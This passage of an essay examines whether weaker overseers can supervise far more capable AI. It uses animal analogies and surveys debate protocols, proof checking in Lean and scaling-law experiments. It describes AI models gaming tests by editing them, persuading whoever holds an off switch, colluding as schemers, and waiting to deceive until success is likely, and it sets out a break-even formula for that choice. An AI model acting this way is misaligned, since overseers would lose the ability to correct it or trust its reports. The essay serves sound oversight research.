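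But in these remarks Li doesn't explain how people would keep their agency if AI became much more capable than they are. On a panel with Hinton in 2026, she called AI a powerful tool that does harm if people use it badly, whereas Hinton worries that AI won't remain a tool.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, mostly agreed with Hinton. Crest Africa quotes him calling the idea "a simplified version of what I've been saying for several years". LeCun wants to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to achieve the objectives people give them, within guardrails. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some of these guardrails, including empathy, subservience to humans and a rule against swinging a robot arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. The two men disagree about who should be in charge, since Hinton thinks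 subservience is hopeless once AI is much more intelligent than people. LeCun's plan also requires somebody to write the guardrails in a form a machine can follow, which is fairly easy for the robot arm rule, but nobody knows how to do it for empathy.

LeCun also pointed out that, as a side effect of parental instincts, people and many other animals look after helpless or cute creatures of other species, even ones they might otherwise eat. Cats seem to take advantage of this. Karen McComb and colleagues (2009) recorded ten cats and found that the cats' purrs contained a high-pitched sound, rather like a baby's cry, when they wanted food. People who had never owned a cat could hear that these purrs were more urgent. This is mildly encouraging for Hinton because it means care can extend to unrelated creatures, but it doesn't do so reliably. Hinton told his audience in Tenerife that people think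 themselves more intelligent than chickens and so don't think chickens deserve rights.

The philosopher Paul Thagard raises another difficulty. He holds that an emotion combines a judgment about one's situation with a perception of changes in one's own body, and he doubts that computers, which lack our physiology, can have emotions like ours. On this view, an AI couldn't care as a mother does, because it has no hormones and can't feel bodily distress. He may be right about emotions, but a system might protect people reliably without feeling anything. It would still be harder to find out whether the system would protect them.

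LeCun has also disputed, in effect, that a mother and her baby are the only model. Futurism quotes an earlier post in which he wrote that "most people have no problem leading groups of people who are smarter than themselves". Hinton's claim covers only large differences in intelligence, so this example doesn't count against it. These leaders also have legal authority that their staff accept. Other examples, if there are any, are more likely to involve animals.

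### A bird that leads people to honey

The greater honeyguide, an African bird about as long as a starling, eats beeswax but can rarely get at any without help. When it finds a bees' nest, it chatters at a person and flies ahead from tree to tree. The person smokes out the bees, chops the nest open and takes the honey, and the bird eats wax left behind. *Guides and cheats* describes other honeyguides that turn up after the person has gone and eat the wax without having guided anyone.

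Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg (2016) studied this partnership among Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique. When hunters followed a guiding bird, they found at least one nest about three-quarters of the time. The hunters attract birds with a loud trill followed by a grunt. To test whether the birds recognise this call, the researchers walked through the bush playing either the call or other human and animal sounds. The call raised the chance of being guided by a honeyguide from 33% to 66%, and the chance of being shown a nest from 16% to 54%.

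Hunters elsewhere also talk to the bird. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, 74 of the 77 hunters who used honeyguides said they made sounds to keep its attention. Some flattered it or promised it some of the honey.

The honeyguide, a bird, gets far more intelligent animals, human hunters, to follow it through the bush and do the dangerous work of opening bees' nests. But the hunters go because they want honey, and the bird can't make them share the comb. Brian Wood and colleagues (2014) found that Hadza hunters in Tanzania bury, burn or hide the leftover comb, apparently so that the birds stay hungry and keep guiding.

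According to a widespread African tradition, a honeyguide denied its reward takes revenge by leading the hunter to a snake or a lion on the next trip. If that were true, the bird would be overseeing the hunter, since it would be noticing that he hadn't rewarded it and punishing him. *To Bees or Not to Bees* confirms that honeyguides in Mozambique do sometimes lead people to animals other than bees. If this were punishment, it should happen more often after trips where the bird got no reward, and the animals should be dangerous to people. The study considers five explanations and concludes that punishment is unlikely. The belief may still benefit honeyguides, because it gives hunters a reason to leave them some wax.

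### Dogs that search travellers

A detection dog comes much closer to overseeing people. It sniffs a traveller's suitcase and sits down if it smells drugs, and then an officer opens the case. The dog has learned from its trainer that finding certain smells earns it a toy, but it doesn't know what smuggling is.

Tadeusz Jezierski and colleagues (2014) tested how well 164 police dogs in Poland could find hidden drugs. The dogs found them in about 88% of trials, indicated a wrong place in 5% and found nothing within ten minutes in 7%. They did considerably worse when searching cars. The smell of drugs lingered for at least a day after the researchers had removed them, so some alerts that look false may be correct responses to drugs that were there earlier.

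Even a dog that makes many mistakes can be useful. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 travellers carry drugs, and the dog alerts to 90% of them and to 1% of everyone else. It will alert 1,089 times and be right 90 times, or about one time in 12. An alert would be far too unreliable to convict someone, but officers would catch 90 smugglers by searching about 1% of the travellers.

Smugglers can't persuade a sniffer dog to ignore them, because it responds only to smells. A human guard understands language and so can be persuaded. Hinton told Zhao that an off switch wouldn't protect us from a much more intelligent AI for this reason, since the AI would persuade whoever was in charge of the switch not to use it.

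Handlers' expectations can affect where they report that their detection dogs have alerted. For a study published in 2011, Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer had 18 dogs and their handlers search four rooms of a church. The researchers told the handlers that each room might contain up to three hidden samples of drugs or explosives, and that red paper marked some of them. There were no samples, so every alert was false. In some places the researchers had hidden sausages and tennis balls to tempt the dogs. The handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches produced none. Alerts were more common at the red paper, which meant something only to the handlers, than at the sausages and balls.

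The study couldn't establish whether the dogs were responding to their handlers' behaviour or the handlers were reporting alerts that hadn't happened. Either would be a problem for anyone who relies on the dog as an independent check. Dogs pay close attention to the person who rewards them, and people tend to see what they expect. The obvious remedy is not to tell the handler which places are under suspicion. Similarly, if an AI model helps a person check another AI's work, it may be safer for the model to give its opinion before it learns what the person thinks.

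### Birds that raise a cuckoo

Common cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. Soon after hatching, the young cuckoo pushes any other eggs and chicks out of the nest, and the foster parents feed the cuckoo, which may grow several times as heavy as they are. Cuckoos succeed because they specialise in exploiting other birds. They aren't obviously more intelligent than the foster parents, so this isn't an example of a large gap in general ability.

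Nick Davies and Michael Brooke (1988) studied reed warblers at Wicken Fen, near Cambridge, where cuckoos had laid in 16% of the nests. The warblers checked their eggs but rejected the cuckoo's in only 19% of those nests. They were more likely to reject a model egg if it looked unlike their own, and a stuffed cuckoo placed near the nest made them more suspicious. Real cuckoos lay in about ten seconds, so the warblers have little chance to see them.

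Rejecting eggs is risky because a warbler may throw out one of its own by mistake. Suppose rejection saves B chicks on average if there is a cuckoo's egg in the nest and costs C chicks if there isn't. If p is the chance that the nest contains a cuckoo's egg, rejection pays only when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If a warbler saves three chicks by rejecting a cuckoo's egg and loses one by rejecting its own, it should reject an egg only when the chance that it is a cuckoo's is above 25%. Davies, Brooke and Alex Kacelnik (1996) estimated that the actual threshold was between 19% and 41%, while cuckoos laid in only about 6% of British reed warbler nests on average. Most warblers with an egg that looks about right therefore do better to leave it alone. Human overseers face the same choice when fraud is rare and false accusations do serious harm, and a deceiver who keeps fraud rare can benefit from their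 caution.

The cuckoo chick looks nothing like a young warbler, but the warblers feed it anyway. Its rapid begging call sounds like a whole nestful of warbler chicks. Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble (1998) put single blackbird or thrush chicks, each about the size of a cuckoo chick, into warbler nests, and the warblers brought them less food than they bring a cuckoo. When the researchers played cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker beside the nest, the warblers brought as much as they bring a cuckoo. The right noise can also set off the drive that Hinton hopes to copy, whatever makes it. An AI built to respond to signs of human distress might respond to another AI that faked them.

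Some hosts do better. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of the nests in which they find a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, according to Naomi Langmore and colleagues (2003). Later research suggests that they recognize the cuckoo by its begging call. The mother sings a particular note to her eggs, and her chicks learn it before they hatch and repeat it when they beg for food. Cuckoo chicks usually get the note wrong because they haven't had time to learn it, so a fairy-wren can detect them without having to outwit the cuckoo.

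### If the stronger party wants to escape

The honeyguide can influence people only while they want honey. In parts of Africa where sugar is easy to buy, people have largely stopped following the birds. A baby is more secure, because a mother who cares about it doesn't want to escape. But if she doesn't care, crying won't help much, since she can shut the door. The baby then depends on neighbours, relatives or the police, who are as capable as she is. Neither the bird nor the baby is an overseer, and an AI that wanted to be rid of us would find it no harder than the honey hunter or the mother would.

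The dog and the host birds judge what is in front of them, and they can resist some deception. A smuggler can seal his package better, switch to a drug the dog has never smelled or bribe the handler. He could also buy a trained dog and try one package after another until the dog missed one. Cuckoos have in effect done this to reed warblers over many generations, because the warblers threw out the worst imitation eggs and the better ones hatched. Developers do something similar if they train a model repeatedly against the same check and keep whichever version passes. They can make deception harder by keeping another check out of training, as the fairy-wren benefits from a password that changes from one mother to another.

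The detection dog is the best answer to the claim that a gap in intelligence as large as the one between chimpanzees and humans would make oversight impossible. It is much less intelligent than the people it inspects, yet it catches some who are trying hard to get past it. It can do this only because it has a better sense of smell than they do and the officer with it has the power to open their suitcases.

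## Can a very simple checker catch a very capable agent?

A detection dog can smell something that the smuggler can't, but some checks work even when the overseer has no such advantage.

A colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him. A friend tells him that one is red and the other green, and he suspects that she is teasing him. He turns his back, tosses a coin, and swaps the balls from hand to hand if it lands heads. Then he turns round, shows her both balls and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, she will be right every time. If they don't, she can only guess, so the chance that a bluffer gets through n rounds is

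(1/2)^n

For 20 rounds, that is about one in a million.

This formula doesn't depend on the friend's intelligence. Identical balls contain no clue about whether he swapped them, so a bluffer a thousand times as intelligent as this one would still have one chance in a million. A smuggler, by contrast, can get past the dog with better packaging.

She might get a clue from the man instead. People who try to act randomly usually fall into patterns, such as alternating too often. If she could predict his swaps 60% of the time, her chance of getting through 20 rounds would rise to about one in 27,000, and at 90% it would be about one in eight. So he needs to flip a coin to decide whether to swap, and keep his expression from revealing the result. He also has to remember whether he swapped the balls and follow the same procedure every time, even when it gets boring.

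A chimpanzee could probably handle the memory this task requires, since chimpanzees are good at tracking a treat under moving cups. But nobody could explain the procedure to it, and it wouldn't understand why one wrong answer should settle the matter. A machine with a motor, a counter and a source of random numbers could do the whole job, though it would be far less intelligent than a chimpanzee by any ordinary standard. Every checking task has a minimum competence below which an overseer does no better than chance, but for this task that minimum has little to do with general intelligence.

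The man learns only that his friend can tell the balls apart. If both are red and one has a scratch he hasn't noticed, she will pass the test and he will wrongly conclude that they differ in colour.

### Checking a sum that nobody could repeat

In the 1980s, computer scientists developed the general theory of such tests, which they call interactive proofs. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with very little that a statement is true. The test must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of any true statement, while giving even the most powerful prover only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

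Suppose a prover claims to have worked out a formula for every combination of 100 inputs, each of which is 0 or 1, and added up the results. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, so the verifier can't repeat the sum. Instead he asks how the total depends on the first input when the other 99 are still added up. The prover answers with a short formula p(x), and the verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) equals the claimed total. Then he picks a random number between 0 and about a billion, puts it in place of the first input, and asks the same question about the second. After 100 rounds every input is a fixed number, and he can work out the original formula once for himself. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number near a billion.)

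If the total is false, the prover's first p(x) must be wrong too. But if the formula never raises an input above its third power, a wrong p(x) can agree with the right one at no more than three values. The verifier's random number would have to hit one of those three for the lie to survive the round. Over 100 rounds, a false total gets through with a probability of at most

100 × 3 / 1,000,000,000

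or three in ten million.

Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, used this technique to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the set of questions that a verifier can settle through an interactive proof in a reasonable time. PSPACE is the set that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it took longer than the age of the universe. "Reasonable" here means the amount grows as a fixed power of the question's length, rather than doubling with every added symbol. One question in PSPACE is which side would win a game of Go with a limited number of turns if both played perfectly. A slow verifier can therefore check answers that he could never have found.

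In the last round, however, the checker has to evaluate the formula at inputs like 417,203,311, although it was built for 0 and 1. Human judgment has no such formula, so nobody can say how good an essay would be if the answer to "Is it honest?" were 417,203,311. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false if the calculation depends on a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. In AI oversight, that black box is human judgment. The paper gets round the problem by having two provers compete.

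### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a competition between two AI systems. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A person judges which system gave the most true, useful information, and one system's gain is the other's loss.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 172 primes below 1,024. Suppose a debater called Alice says there are 173. She has to split her count, so she claims 97 below 512 and 76 from 512 up. Her opponent, Bob, says the second figure is wrong, so Alice splits that one too. After ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to check Alice's addition and test that number. If the range went up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate would take 100 rounds, and the judge's work in each would be hardly any harder.

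Irving and his co-authors show that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly. The judge may also need to read only a little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a calculation of a billion steps, the judge reads about 30 bits to find that step and three more to check it.

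These results rest on the strong assumption that both debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob always knows which half of Alice's answer is false. They also assume that Bob wants to win and won't collude with Alice against the judge, the way Cotra's schemers might work together against the heir. Irving and colleagues add that debate is useless if the decisive fact is never revealed, as when two debaters argue over whether a coin landed heads and nobody ever shows the coin.

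The judge also has to get the last step right, which is easy when the question is about a prime number but harder when the question is moral or a debater is persuasive. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and his co-authors say that experiments will have to establish where that is true. They call the comparison with complexity theory an analogy.

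### A flaw that neither side can find

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, and in 2020 they described a problem they could not fix. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an obfuscated argument, which contained a fatal error that nobody could find.

Their simplest illustration, slightly tidied up, uses a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so both debaters know that this one has factors. One factor must be smaller than the number's square root. The dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no factor in the lower part of the range up to the square root and none in the upper part. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. But to say which, she would have to make progress on finding the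 factor, and that may be beyond any computer she has.

The liar can keep dividing claims. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and exactly one is false. A judge who could check 20 at random would have about a 2% chance of finding it. The liar can also make the same complaint about the honest side's argument, which relies on a long proof that the quick test works. He can say it must contain an error, though he can't say where. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step she looks at seems fine.

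Barnes and Christiano admit that this trick would be easy to recognise and ban. But they found that people could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions in their study, and that those arguments looked no different from honest ones.

This also undermines the prime-counting debate. Bob could defeat Alice there only because he could count the primes in each half. If he is an ordinary AI system with about the same ability as Alice, she can hide the correct answer, even without knowing it herself, by choosing a breakdown that is too hard for either of them.

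Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for the debaters to search thoroughly, or if its conclusion would hold despite a few errors. Most people who have replied to their objection have tried to use one of these exceptions.

### Writing everything down, or guessing where the errors are

Doubly-efficient debate, proposed in 2023 by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, requires the debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest opponent can then find the flaw with an amount of work that grows reasonably with the length of the argument, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The judge checks a fixed number of steps, however long the argument is. If an AI drafted a contract, for example, a lawyer would read only the few sentences that the two debaters disagreed about.

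A simple checker can only check an argument that somebody is able to write down. An experienced doctor may be right to be 90% sure of a diagnosis because she has seen hundreds of similar patients, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check. An AI that has learned from millions of cases may have much more knowledge of this kind.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob no longer has to say which is false. Instead, he gives each a probability of being true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. Hiding a flaw in her argument no longer helps her, because if neither of them can find it, she can't show that any of Bob's estimates is unreasonable, and he wins.

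Honest arguments can fail too. Imagine one that depends on 100 independent steps, all of them true. Bob says that each is 99% likely. Alice can hardly call this unreasonable, but together his estimates give the conclusion a probability of only 37%. The method therefore rejects true claims if every available argument for them is this fragile. This is the safer kind of error, since a judge who rejects too much will lose some useful work but won't approve a false claim. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Three of the paper's present authors found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

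*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each question. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it, and Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of her 66 must be wrong. Bob can pick one at random and have about a one in four chance of catching her, without knowing which papers are bad. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single bad one could be enough to overturn it, and Bob's chance falls to one in 50. So the rules let Bob object that an argument is too fragile, and Alice loses if he is right.

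A number called the fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures this fragility. Bob catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ at each level of the argument. If Alice has to break down her claims d times before they are simple enough for a person to judge, his chance is at least

(1/ρ)^d

With ρ at 4 and five levels, Bob has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching her in each repetition, so he would need about 3,100 repetitions for a 95% chance. Checking everything would mean judging 99⁵ claims, or about 9.5 billion. But if every step of an argument has to be true, ρ is the number of steps, and random checks save no work.

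Li and colleagues also prove that no set of rules that treats human judgment as a black box can do substantially better. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes a method with a single prover, but as Li and colleagues summarise it, that method also needs either a calculation that can survive some wrong answers or judgments with a special algebraic structure. Games of this kind therefore solve the obfuscation problem for arguments that can survive some errors, but probably can't solve it for fragile ones. Experiments on whether people and AI systems can play these games well have given mixed results.

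### A small program that checks proofs

One wrong step can ruin a mathematical proof. But in principle, mathematicians can write a proof in such detail that every step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can then check every step, which is better than checking a few at random.

Programs that do this are called proof assistants, and Lean is the one most AI developers use. Its core, the kernel, is a fairly small program that checks whether the rules allow each step. The kernel cannot find a proof itself, so it has far less mathematical ability than whoever wrote the proof. It applies the same test whether a step came from a student, a Fields medallist or an AI that no human can follow.

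A simple checker can also do better than human experts at checking. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal spheres can't be packed more tightly than the way grocers stack oranges. The proof relied on extensive computer calculation. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. Hales then led a team that wrote a version that proof assistants could check, finishing in 2014.

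That project took more than a decade, but AI can now do much of the translation. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to produce its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Writing and checking the formal version took another 17 hours.

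On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Many of the proofs came with Lean versions. OpenAI warned that some of the proofs without them could contain errors.

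The warning was justified within a day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (a plus where there should have been a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which draws on the website Retraction Watch, says that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, and that a company representative said about half of the results were published without full verification. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) says that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version.

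The kernel would reject a sign error that a tired referee might miss on page 60. Without a formal proof, readers are back in the position of the judge in a debate, with a long argument by a more capable author and no easy way to find the flaw. OpenAI had avoided this problem in August by publishing ten results with a Lean proof for each. Lean lets people write "sorry" in place of a step they haven't proved yet, but according to Quartz (2026), OpenAI's proofs contained no such gaps.

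### What exactly did the computer prove?

The kernel checks that a proof establishes a particular formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it does, and mistakes here are easy to overlook. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. A person who writes "a − b" and forgets this may prove a different theorem from the one they intended. Worse, if a theorem's assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows. A model could prove that every even prime above 2 is a perfect square, and the kernel would rightly accept the proof, because there are no such primes.

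The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts its customers' names, and asks for a formal proof that the output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes all the names would pass, since an empty list is in order. The company should also have required that the output contain the same names as the input.

These mistakes are much easier to check for than errors in a long proof. The statement of a theorem may take a page when its proof takes thousands, and for a famous problem many experts know the correct statement. The definitions it uses often come from a shared library that other mathematicians have already checked. But finding the mistakes still requires someone who understands the question. If developers reward a model for every theorem it proves and let it choose the wording, it may learn to pick statements that sound impressive but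 are easy to prove. Developers can prevent this by settling the statement before the model begins.

A correct proof may also be of little use to people who can't follow it. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the new paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. This may hardly matter for training a model to prove theorems, because developers can use the kernel to decide whether to reward a proof that none of them understands. But mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true so that they can use the ideas elsewhere, and they still have to decide whether a result is new or worth having.

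### When the size of the gap doesn't matter

The colour-blind man and Lean's kernel can both check someone far more capable because a false claim fails their tests regardless of who makes it. Someone bluffing about the balls lacks the information to answer reliably, and no sequence of steps the kernel permits leads to a false conclusion, provided its rules are sound. A test that catches liars only because they are careless, such as asking a stranger to name a child's parents, doesn't protect against a better liar.

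The agent must also be unable to predict or interfere with the test. A bluffer who can see the coin will pass, and so will a model that can rewrite the program that marks its work. Li and colleagues mention that AI systems trained to write software often find ways to cheat when the set-up is slightly wrong, for instance by editing the tests so that they always pass. Some of these models later behaved dishonestly in tasks unrelated to programming. A more capable agent is likely to be better at finding such flaws, including bugs in the kernel, so the size of the gap matters again if the checker is badly built or guarded.

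Finally, the overseer must be able to express what she wants in a form that the test covers. Most of the work people give to AI doesn't meet this condition. Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent doing a social science research project. Its instructions will be fairly general and will leave out many things that any competent researcher takes for granted, such as not calculating results for hundreds of subgroups and then building the paper around the most surprising one. If an agent compares 200 subgroups that don't really differ from everyone else, about ten will still look significant at the usual 5% level. If the agent reports one of those ten, a program can confirm that the arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion will still be worthless.

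An overseer could add a rule against this and require the agent to keep a log of every comparison it makes. But she has to think of the rule first, and there will be other shortcuts she hasn't thought of. Even when no strict check covers a whole job, developers can use one for part of it. For example, they could ask for a formal proof that a hospital's software never gives a patient more than the maximum dose of a drug, but a doctor would have to decide whether the patient should be taking the drug at all.

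## Does supervision weaken steadily as the gap grows, or collapse at some point?

Most oversight depends on somebody's judgment, which should become less reliable as the gap in ability widens. Proof checking in Lean is an exception, because its kernel checks an AI's proof as reliably as a student's. The conclusion of the chimpanzee argument is that this judgment will fail completely. People who expect an abrupt breakdown may mean any of four things, and the comparisons with apes, children and dogs don't all suggest the same one.

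An overseer may fall below the minimum competence needed to check the work. A chimpanzee checking a ledger, for example, would do no better than chance, regardless of who kept it.

Supervision may collapse even if the supervisor's ability stays the same, because the one being supervised may start to deceive once it can succeed. The child who inherits a company in Cotra's analogy faces this danger, since a schemer she hires will run it well until the day he controls it.

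A steady decline in supervision may go unnoticed until something visibly fails. Jackie Coogan, for example, learned only as an adult how little remained of the money he had earned as a child.

Small error rates may also compound. A detection dog that catches 90% of smugglers is doing well, but its chance of catching all of 100 smugglers is about 1 in 38,000. An overseer who is right 99% of the time and makes 500 independent decisions has a 0.7% chance of making no mistakes.

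### A smooth curve that looks like a cliff

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the overseen wins. They give each side an Elo rating, the score that chess players use to compare their strength. If the overseen's rating is D points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

| Overseen's lead in points | 0 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
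|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's chance of winning | 50% | 24% | 9% | 1% |

The overseer's odds fall steadily along this curve. Every extra 400 points divides them by ten, so they are 1 to 1 at a gap of 0, 1 to 10 at 400, and 1 to 100 at 800. Someone who tested oversight only at gaps of 0 and 800 would find that it worked half the time at 0 and almost never at 800, and might well conclude that it had collapsed somewhere in between.

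The decline could also feel like a collapse to people living through it. An overseer who leads by 400 Elo points wins ten games in eleven, but that falls to one in eleven if she trails by 400. If an AI gains 800 points in two years while its overseer stays the same, she could go from catching nearly everything to catching nearly nothing, even though the curve has no break.

*ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots offer useful help that nobody asked for, contains a similar case. On one type of task, small models almost never passed and the leading models sometimes did, as if the ability appeared only at a certain size. When the researchers converted the pass rates to log odds, the scale that Elo ratings use, the 16 models lay on roughly parallel lines. That would happen if the models differed mainly in overall ability, though the researchers think differences in training also mattered.

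A very low success rate across a large gap is weak evidence of an abrupt breakdown. To find one, researchers would have to measure oversight at several gaps and show that the odds of success suddenly start falling much faster as the gap grows.

### The ability a task requires

A person's skill at a particular oversight task needn't match her general ability. Engels and colleagues model the relation between the two in three parts. Skill is flat below some minimum of general ability, g₁, because the player can't really play. Between g₁ and a higher level, g₂, it rises in a straight line:

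skill = skill at the minimum + α × (g − g₁)

Here g is general ability, and α is how much skill each extra point of g adds. Above g₂, skill levels off because nobody can play any better. The paper illustrates the floor with a toddler, who never wins at chess, and the ceiling with noughts and crosses, which always ends in a draw between perfect players.

Engels and colleagues tested this model on a counting game in which players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. They asked language models to write programs that play the game. The weakest models' programs all played about equally badly. Beyond that level, more capable models wrote steadily better programs, until the models found the winning strategy and the improvement stopped.

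In this model, the minimum depends on the task, not the opponent. A toddler who doesn't know how chess pieces move will lose to a club player as surely as to a world champion. So people who can already do a task don't fall below its minimum just because the gap grows. They are more likely to fall below the minimum because developers give AI harder work. Someone who could check a model's school essays may be unable to tell whether its physics is right.

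If people reach the minimum on different tasks at different times, oversight as a whole would decline gradually even if each loss were sudden.

The model has no sudden jumps, so fitting it to data can't rule them out. But a large α would have nearly the same effect as a jump. If α is 5, an overseer who is 200 points less able than one with an even chance of winning has about 1,000 points less skill at the task and wins about 0.3% of the time.

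### Four games between language models

Engels and colleagues then had language models oversee one another in four games. They measured each model's general ability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers.

| Game | Overseer's task | Overseer's skill as general ability rises | Overseen's skill as general ability rises |
|---|---|---|---|
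| Mafia | Work out which of six players is secretly eliminating the others | Rises steeply | Rises less steeply |
| Debate | Decide which of two models is arguing for the right answer | Rises | Stays flat |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a program with a deliberate hidden flaw | Rises slightly | Rises steeply |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping in a role-play | Rises | Stays mostly flat |

If the overseers are AI systems that also improve, both columns matter. Human overseers stay about as able as they are now, so for them only the rise in the overseen model's skill matters. That skill hardly rose in Debate and Wargames, so an overseer of fixed ability would have done about as well against the strongest model as against the weakest. In Backdoor Code, the same overseer would have done worse against the strongest model.

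Even the Backdoor Code result is less alarming than it looks. The stronger models did better because more of their altered programs worked as intended. Among the programs that worked, overseers found the stronger models' flaws as easily as the weaker models'. The overseers also started with an advantage, and even the strongest models did little better than break even against the weakest overseers.

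The Debate result held for three of the four sets of questions, while on the fourth neither side's skill changed much. The researchers' forum post summarizing the paper, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, describes the Wargames result slightly differently from the paper, with the overseen side's skill also rising, but more slowly than the overseer's.

These are small, artificial games, and the models' general ratings covered only 274 points. The researchers extend their lines well beyond that range when they estimate how a chain of overseers would fare with a gap of 400 points. A flat line is especially hard to extend because, under their three-part model, debaters' skill may have been flat for either of two reasons. Either no debater could do any better, or all of them were still below the minimum needed to mislead a judge. The second possibility would be bad news, and the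 AI models that out-persuaded champion debaters in 2026 are a reason to take it seriously.

The models were also playing roles the researchers had given them. Inventing an escape plan for a story is much easier than carrying one out. In Backdoor Code, many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a person, because they only had to get past automated tests and another model.

### An agent that waits until it can win

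Because Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive, their games can't show when a model would start to do so of its own accord. A simple calculation shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose an agent gains G if its deception succeeds and loses L if the overseer catches it. It should expect to come out ahead only if its chance of success is greater than

L / (G + L)

If an agent would lose nine times as much by being caught misbehaving as it would gain by succeeding, it needs a 90% chance of success to break even. On the Elo curve, it reaches that chance with a lead of about 382 points over its overseer. With a smaller lead, an agent that calculates perfectly never tries, and the overseer sees only good behaviour. With a slightly larger lead, it tries and succeeds about nine times out of ten, so a small change in relative skill can make supervision collapse.

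An overseer can't predict this by counting the deceptions she has caught. She could learn more by asking a model to try to deceive her and measuring how often it succeeds. The four games do roughly that, so prompted deception is a reasonable way to measure an agent's ability to deceive, though it reveals little about its willingness.

Real agents are unlikely to calculate so well, and some will overestimate their chances and try too early. At a lead of 200 points, the overseer catches 24% of attempts, so if 20 agents try independently, the chance that she misses them all is about 0.4%. Catching even one would warn her before the gap became much wider. But 20 copies of one model might all wait for the same moment, in which case their attempts would not be independent.

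Investigators could reconstruct the incidents of 2026 afterwards, so the agents seem more likely to have acted too early than to have waited for a good opportunity. This is mildly reassuring, but an agent that waited and succeeded wouldn't be among the known cases.

### What strong models learn from weak ones

Leopold Aschenbrenner's hope that good behaviour will carry over to work nobody can check drew on experiments he helped to run at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used weak language models as stand-ins for human overseers. They trained a small model to do a task, had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers. They then calculated how much of the gap the weak labels had recovered:

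(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60%, and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct answers but 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, the share is a half. A share of zero would mean that the strong model scored the same as its supervisor.

The effect of a wider gap depended on the task. On 22 language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the strong models recovered more than 20% even with very weak supervisors. Larger models generally recovered more, and the largest often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, the strong models could recover over 40% when the gap was small but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors, and larger models recovered less. When predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer, the strong models usually recovered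 about 10% and rarely more than 20%, even across fairly small gaps.

Unfortunately, predicting people's preferences is the task closest to RLHF, and Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research. But in virtually all their experiments the strong model did better than its supervisor, so nothing here resembles the complete failure of a chimpanzee trying to oversee a human. The chess results come closest to that failure, but even there success declined gradually as the gap grew.

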